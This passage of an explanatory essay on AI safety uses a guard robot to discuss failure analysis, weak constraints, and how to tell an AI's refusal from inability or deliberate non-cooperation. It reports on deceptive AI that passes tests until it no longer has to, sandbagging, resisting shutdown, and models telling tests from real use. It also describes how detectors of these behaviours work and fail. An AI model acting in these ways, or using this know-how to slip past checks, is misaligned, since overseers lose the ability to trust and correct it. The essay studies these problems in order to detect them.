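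Commenters on Byrnes's essay suggested several possible solutions. One pointed out that AI companies already write large specifications for their current models and keep extending them. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability in narrow tasks, much as car engineers make vehicles safer without solving every traffic problem. Byrnes replied that this would be like testing cars only on the dry indoor track. His reply applies well to an AI that runs a company in a changing world, but less well to a guard robot, whose fenced yard looks much the same every night.

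A third commenter proposed redundancy. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behave well, they might keep the others in check, as institutions do with unreliable people. That depends on the AIs having different flaws, but copies of one model probably have the same ones.

A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems said that once reliability reaches about 99.9%, each further improvement requires spending far more money and giving up far more features and speed.

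### Specifying what must not happen

One commenter recommended the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because it doesn't require anyone to specify everything a system should do. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and then identify the states in which circumstances outside the system's control could cause one. The commenter's example was a device that lightning must not strike. Its designers can't control lightning, so they treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as the unsafe state and design the device to avoid it.

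For the guard robot, "within a leg's reach of a person while moving fast" is an unsafe state. The analysts draw a diagram of everything that can give the robot commands, from the security firm to the AI controller and the force limiter, and of the information that each receives back. For every command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the guard robot |
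|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The AI controller does not slow the robot down near a person |
| Someone gives it when it is harmful | A guard cuts the power while the robot is standing over a colleague |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The stop order arrives after the leg has hit someone |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The force limiter lets the leg push again before the person is free |

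Finally, the analysts work out what could lead to each unsafe command and write requirements to prevent it. This can reveal dangers that arise even when no part fails. In the second example, the switch works perfectly when the guard cuts the power, so a list of part failures would omit the danger.

The method suits the guard robot better than an AI that runs a company, because people can list most of the ways a robot can hurt someone. It can add missing branches to a fault tree, but it doesn't produce probabilities, so engineers have to find those elsewhere. They can also still overlook an unsafe state.

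### Would many weak constraints keep an AI safe?

If nobody can write a complete rule for good behaviour, an AI might rely on many incomplete ones. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) uses this idea to argue against popular stories of AI disaster. In one, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. In another, which Loosemore calls the "Smiley Tiling Berserker", an AI that has learned to recognise happiness from smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them.

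Loosemore thinks an AI would behave like this only if it treated its conclusions as beyond question, even when its programmers told it that they had made a mistake. He finds the stories incoherent because an AI intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong.

He prefers a design in which a great many weak constraints influence each decision and no single one settles it. If the guard robot's AI controller were deciding whether to leave the yard, the standing order, the map, the hour and the fact that nobody has called the robot in would all weigh against leaving. A mistake about one of them would not be enough to make the robot leave.

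Loosemore does not quantify how safe this would be. He calls the disaster stories "extremely implausible" and writes that his alternative "does not appear to suffer from" the same unstable behaviour. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he goes further and says that such systems will be "inherently stable". His main evidence is the roughly seven billion people who already have minds of this kind. Their existence shows that the design can produce intelligence, but people also attack one another and desert their posts.

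A reader of the longer version objected that an AI pursues the goal in its code, even if it understands that its programmers wanted something else. The AI could therefore admit that they had made a mistake and have no reason to correct it. Loosemore replied that the reader was only repeating the position he had criticised in his essay. But his argument does have a gap here, because an AI can know that its conclusion may be wrong without wanting a different goal.

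In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) accepts Loosemore's point that an AI that misunderstood people as badly as the one with the dopamine drip would have failed much simpler tests long before it became powerful. He still worries about an AI that understands people well but has learned different values. It might realise that its developers would change those values if they found out, and so behave well in every test until it no longer had to. He calls this the deceptive turn. He offers it as a possibility, and thinks careful researchers will probably be able to make AI safe. But if it happened, passing more tests would not be evidence that the AI was safe, because it would have the same motive to pass each one.

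The strength of weak constraints can be tested with numbers. Suppose six constraints discourage the guard robot from going berserk, and each fails 1 time in 10. If the robot goes berserk only when all six fail, and they fail independently, the chance is

(1/10)⁶ = 1/1,000,000

The calculation favors Loosemore's design, because other constraints can override a weak one. If any four failures out of six are enough, the chance rises to about 1 in 790.

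Now suppose that one shared cause disables all six constraints 1 time in 1,000. The developers may have trained all of them on the same data, for example, and small datasets can change a model's behaviour in ways that reviewers don't notice. Even if all six must fail, the total is

1/1,000 + (999/1,000) × (1/10)⁶ ≈ 1/1,000

The shared cause makes the failure about 1,000 times as likely as the first calculation suggested. Six more constraints of the same kind would reduce the independent part of the chance to one in a trillion, but the total would stay at one in 1,000. The common-cause factor applies here too, but to an AI's motives instead of two safeguards.

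*Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the assumption that the chance of disaster can never fall below some high level, however many such constraints developers add. People often rely on this assumption when they point out a loophole in one rule, then in the next, and conclude that adding rules is pointless. In the example, the first three constraints are worth adding because they reduce the chance from certainty to about 1 in 500. The next three can at most halve it, because the shared cause sets a floor of 1 in 1,000.

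The manufacturer can reduce the chance below that minimum only by adding a safeguard that the shared cause doesn't affect. For example, a mechanical force limiter that the AI controller cannot change would reduce the chance of an injury from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000 if the limiter fails 1 time in 100.

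## How could a safety check tell refusal from inability?

At two in the morning, the security firm orders its guard robot to walk to the north gate and photograph the lock. Ten minutes later the robot is still standing beside its charging hut. The command log shows no orders from outsiders, but the picture from the yard camera doesn't tell the firm whether it needs a mechanic, a programmer or a different AI model. A failed order like this has five possible explanations:

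- The machine is broken. A knee motor has burnt out, for example.
- The AI controller can't do the task. Snow covers the path, and the model has never learned to walk on snow.
- The AI controller misunderstood. It took the order to apply to the next patrol, which starts at three.
- The robot refused as designed. A lorry is reversing across the path, and a safety rule keeps the robot away from moving vehicles.
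- The AI controller is not cooperating. It is able to walk to the gate and has understood the order, but it withholds the work.

All five can look the same from outside. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well language models support people in a crisis, notes that a model that leaves something out of a written reply produces the same output as a model that is unable to include it. Telling any two of the explanations apart requires a further observation, which is different for each pair.

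| Explanations | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Broken machine or inability | The same AI controller succeeds on an identical robot in working order if the first machine was broken, and fails there too if it lacks the skill |
| Broken machine or misunderstanding | A clearer order cures a misunderstanding but not a dead motor |
| Broken machine or designed refusal | The refusal ends when the lorry drives away, and the fault does not |
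| Broken machine or non-cooperation | A test program that bypasses the AI controller can still make a sound robot walk |
| Inability or misunderstanding | A model that lacks only the skill can still mark the right gate on a map and give the right time |
| Inability or designed refusal | The log names a rule, and the robot goes once the rule no longer applies |
| Inability or non-cooperation | The robot has done the task before in the same conditions, or does it when the consequences change |
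| Misunderstanding or designed refusal | The robot's stated reason refers to the order that the firm actually gave |
| Misunderstanding or non-cooperation | The model restates the order correctly and still does not carry it out |
| Designed refusal or non-cooperation | A written rule covers the case, and the robot refuses openly whenever the rule applies |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A robot with a weak knee may also have misread the time.

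A safety check can start by asking the robot, but the answer needs checking. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports that language models sometimes say they can't do things they demonstrably can.

*DistressBench* shows one way to check. The researchers paired each inadequate reply with one that met the missing criterion, and asked the model that had written the inadequate reply which was better to send. In a second condition, they told the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the lost marks, the model chose the right reply when told the criterion but not when asked which was better. Only 4% came from models that couldn't tell the two replies apart. Most of the time, then, the model could recognise a reply that met the criterion, although recognising one can be easier than writing one. The result also doesn't explain why the models left things out, and having a different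 idea of a good reply is not the same as withholding work.

### Building the check

The firm can test the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Before it starts, it should send someone to cover the yard. It should also copy the robot's logs, because a restart may erase them.

The check begins with a hardware self-test. A simple program, separate from the AI controller, moves each joint by a set amount and compares the result with the sensor readings. It also tests the battery and radio, and checks the robot's satellite position against a beacon on the gatepost. Passing makes a hardware fault less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some faults appear only in certain conditions. A robot that failed in the rain should therefore repeat the test in the rain.

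Next, the firm gives the robot a task that its AI controller has already shown it can do, as similar as possible to the one that failed. Suppose the robot has reached the north gate on 98% of earlier attempts. If failures are independent, three in a row would happen by chance only about 8 times in a million, so something has probably changed. If it had reached the gate only 60% of the time, three failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time and would be much weaker evidence of a change. The change could be harmless, such as snow or a software update that removed a skill. Running the previous version of the model on the same robot would test whether an update was the cause.

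The firm then repeats the order in different words and makes its priority explicit. It might tell the robot to go to the north gate now, even if this interrupts charging, and to restate the order before moving. If the robot now goes, its earlier failure to go probably came from a misunderstanding or a conflict between instructions, like the one that disappeared when Google DeepMind clarified its shutdown instructions. But the lorry may also have left in the meantime. To check, the firm can try the old wording again, then the new. If the old wording fails again and the new wording works again, the wording probably made the difference.

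In the fourth step, the firm keeps the task the same but changes what it says is at stake. In half the trials, it tells the AI controller that the result is for a maintenance record. In the other half, it says that the result will decide whether another model replaces this one. If the robot lacks the skill, the stated stakes shouldn't affect its success rate. If it reached the gate in 18 of 20 trials under one description and 9 of 20 under the other, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 0.6% of the time. That would be evidence against inability, but the firm would still have to rule out a designed refusal, since some safety rules legitimately depend on the stakes. The descriptions should also be about equally long and clear, or the test will again measure the effect of wording.

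Finally, during ordinary work, the firm gives the robot unannounced orders to stop moving, to hold its position and keep watching, or to return to the hut. The firm records how long the robot takes to comply and how far it travels before it does. Some orders should arrive in the middle of a job, because models that resisted shutdown in laboratory tests did so with a task unfinished. The person giving the order should stay out of the robot's reach and have an emergency stop that works independently of the AI controller.

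A robot given three orders a week would take almost two years to reach the 300 failure-free orders needed to estimate its chance of ignoring an order at below 1 in 100. Ten robots could reach that total in ten weeks, provided they all run the same version of the model.

Suppose the robot passes the self-test, has often done the task before, restates the order correctly and has no rule against it, but goes to the gate only when told that the result doesn't matter. Non-cooperation would then be the best explanation, though an intermittent fault could produce the same pattern by coincidence. The firm should take the robot off duty without waiting for certainty, but it needs to know the cause to choose a repair, since a new motor won't fix a model that withholds work.

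### Noticing an empty post

The firm can investigate only if it knows that something has gone wrong. A watchdog timer automatically detects one kind of failure, a frozen program. It works like the timer for a lost link, except that the robot's main program has to keep restarting it. If the program stops doing so, the timer reaches zero, and a separate circuit puts the robot in a safe state or restarts its computer.

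A watchdog can miss a partial failure, because one part of a program may keep restarting the counter after another part has frozen. Designers can reduce this risk by having the program restart the counter only after all the important parts have reported that they are running. The watchdog still won't respond to an AI controller that withholds work, because the controller's program is running normally.

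Regular status reports cover more cases. Suppose the guard robot sends its position, battery level and current task every 30 seconds, and the firm's computer raises an alarm after three missing reports. If the reports stop as the robot walks away at 1.5 metres per second, it will have gone 135 metres by the time the alarm goes off. An alarm after one missing report would be faster, but if 1% of reports get lost, there would be about 14 false alarms in a 12-hour night. Waiting for three cuts this to about one false alarm in two years if the losses are independent, but they often aren't, since a lorry that blocks one report may block the next two.

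The alarm doesn't show why the robot has gone silent. Its battery may be flat, its radio may be broken or jammed, or it may have walked out of range. Reports can also arrive on time but be wrong. A robot with a wet satellite receiver would keep reporting a position inside the fence while it walked down the road. A reader on the gatepost that detects a tag on the robot's body would reveal the error, because it doesn't rely on the robot's own calculation of its position.

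### Refusals that operators want

A check that treats every refusal as a defect would penalise robots for following their safety rules. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, list ten situations in which a robot might not comply. Two are forms of inability, such as a flat battery. In others, the robot could obey but has a reason not to. For example, a robot guide dog refuses to cross because a car is running a red light, and a nurse robot sets aside a request for water so it can help a patient whose heart may be stopping.

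Few people object to a robot that declines a task it can't do, but other grounds for refusal are disputed, as Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) explain in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*. They argue that anyone can lead away a robot that lacks these other grounds. In one of their examples, a care-home robot that is supposed to stay in the common area leaves its post because it obeys the wrong person, a resident who asks for help in her room.

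Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* points out that people also give mistaken or confused instructions, and that some try to deceive robots. Unlawful orders are the clearest case for refusal. Armies train soldiers to obey but expect them to use judgement when an order seems illegal, and Gordon Briggs accepts this as a model for machines in Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*.

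One argument against letting robots disobey is that they can be wrong. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary. A rule for refusal also gives a burglar another predictable reaction to exploit, since driving up and down would keep the guard robot away from the gate. Permission to refuse also makes non-cooperation harder to detect, because an AI controller that withholds work can cite a safety rule.

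Slavkovik and colleagues propose that people should be able to override some refusals if they have the authority and accept liability. A user could override a refusal that protects only the user, or one based on law or ethics. In an emergency, a user could also override a refusal that protects the machine or its schedule. Nobody could override a refusal that protects other people. The proposal is not entirely consistent, because elsewhere they say that a guide dog's owner should not be able to order it into the road.

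Matthias Scheutz, who co-wrote the study of the underwater robot Sentry, takes a stricter view of the law, writing in The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* that robots should never perform illegal actions. That seems too strict for another of Slavkovik's examples, a robot taxi whose passenger wants an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. But a robot's refusal of an unlawful military order would be useless if the commander who gave the order could also authorise an override. The ban on overriding refusals that protect other people would cover most such orders, so it matters more than whether the action is legal.

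Scheutz has also built robots that explain their refusals. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) sets five conditions for a robot to accept an order. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, have a duty to obey this person, and break no rule by obeying. The first three concern ability and timing, while the other two give it grounds to refuse by design. The conditions don't cover a robot that meets all five and still withholds the work.

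In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot called Nao, standing at the edge of a raised surface, to walk forward. The robot checked its sonar, found no support ahead and said it could not do that. When the person repeated the order, the program used the stored sonar result and a rule that allows the robot to decline anything that might harm someone, including itself. The robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. After the person promised to catch it and gave the order again, the robot walked forward.

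The Nao demonstration was a proof of concept, and the researchers had partly written the explanations by hand. It also shows that a robot's wording can mislead, because Nao said it "cannot" do something it was capable of doing. But the explanation came from the same stored fact that had blocked the order, so an operator could test it by moving the robot away from the edge. A language model's explanation is not guaranteed to be linked to its behaviour in this way. In *DistressBench*, when a model received its own account of what had gone wrong, the result met the missing criterion only 53% of the time.

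People respond to a robot's objections. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured cans. It protested when they chose the red tower, which they had seen it finish building, and gave in only after repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half ended the task before it gave in. A justified refusal can therefore stop someone from doing harm, but an unjustified one may work just as well, since nothing important depended on the red tower.

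A useful refusal is open, gives a reason that someone can check, and can include an alternative. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate above its rated capacity, and the robot offers to fetch a dolly instead. The supervisor can then look up the crate's weight and see whether the robot brings the dolly. Briggs and colleagues warn against robots that appear to accept an order and never carry it out, partly because this misleads people about the machine. No safety rule excuses the guard robot for answering "okay" if it then stays beside its hut.

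### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 AI system in 1,000 is non-cooperative, and a check catches 90% of those but also gives a false alarm for 2% of the others. Among 100,000 systems, 100 are non-cooperative, and the check catches 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 cooperative ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4%

Most alarms are false because cooperative systems are much more common. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of AI controllers is non-cooperative. If it were 1 in 10, the same alarm would be right 83% of the time.

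If a second, independent check has the same error rates, it flags 81 of the 90 non-cooperative systems again, but only about 40 of the 1,998 cooperative ones. About 67% of the systems flagged by both checks are then non-cooperative. However, requiring both flags lowers the share of non-cooperative systems caught from 90% to 81%.

People may treat a first alarm as proof, because they readily see intentions in machines. To counter this bias, some scientists recommend a rule that an AI's behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability unless theory gives a reason to expect that ability. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) rejects this rule because, stated exactly, it implies that failing a test is evidence for the feature that the theory requires. The calculation avoids both mistakes by treating an alarm as evidence but not proof. An alarm raises the chance of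 non-cooperation from 0.1% to 4%, which is a good reason to run another check but not to scrap the robot.

The second check helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first one's, and they rarely are. A robot with a stiff knee that the self-test missed will be slow in both checks, and an ambiguous order will cause the same model to make the same error twice. Suppose the second check repeats half of the false alarms and 95% of the correct ones. About 86 non-cooperative systems and 999 cooperative ones would then be flagged twice, so only 8% of the systems flagged twice would be non-cooperative.

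Repeated checks can also miss the same problem each time. If a model cooperates whenever a certain instructor gives the orders, it will pass every check that instructor runs. The firm should therefore change as much as it can between checks, including the staff, the task and the robot's body.

Copies of one model share its flaws. If the 1 in 1,000 figure is the share of models that are non-cooperative, a firm with 1,000 identical robots probably has no non-cooperative ones, but all 1,000 could be non-cooperative.

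### What published trials have found

Researchers use "sandbagging" to mean deliberately underperforming on a test. Several recent trials have measured how well people can detect it, but all of them involved language models that answered questions or used software, not robots.

One method is adapted from tests for faked memory loss. Suppose the firm repeatedly asks the AI controller which of four gates is open. A model that can't tell will be right about a quarter of the time. If it is wrong 40 times in a row, it almost certainly has the information, because guessing would produce that result only about once in 100,000 attempts. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three small models told to underperform. Their scores fell, but never below chance. Two of the three had largely ignored the instruction, so the trial is weak evidence about larger models that would follow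 it.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, told models to be unusually cautious on some or all of the questions in a safety test, then looked for improbable patterns of results, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave testers five models, two of which underperformed, and allowed them more methods in a second round.

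| Trial | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | 0 of 12 sets of answers | 0 of 24 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, caution on some questions | 90% to 97% | 10% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, caution on all questions | 35% | 10% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first round | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second round | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues raised detection to between 94% and 97% in every case by also comparing each model with its own earlier results. This supports keeping records of what a robot's AI controller could do when it was new. But a 10% false-alarm rate is high for a rare problem. If 1 system in 1,000 were non-cooperative and a check detected 90% of them at that false-alarm rate, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Taylor and colleagues consider their sample too small to estimate detection rates.

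Asking a model whether it underperforms can also produce false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), one honest model gave false admissions on 3 of 11 such questions and another on 6 of 11, while three others gave none. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that models can often tell a test from ordinary use, so passing a test is limited evidence of how a robot will behave at work.
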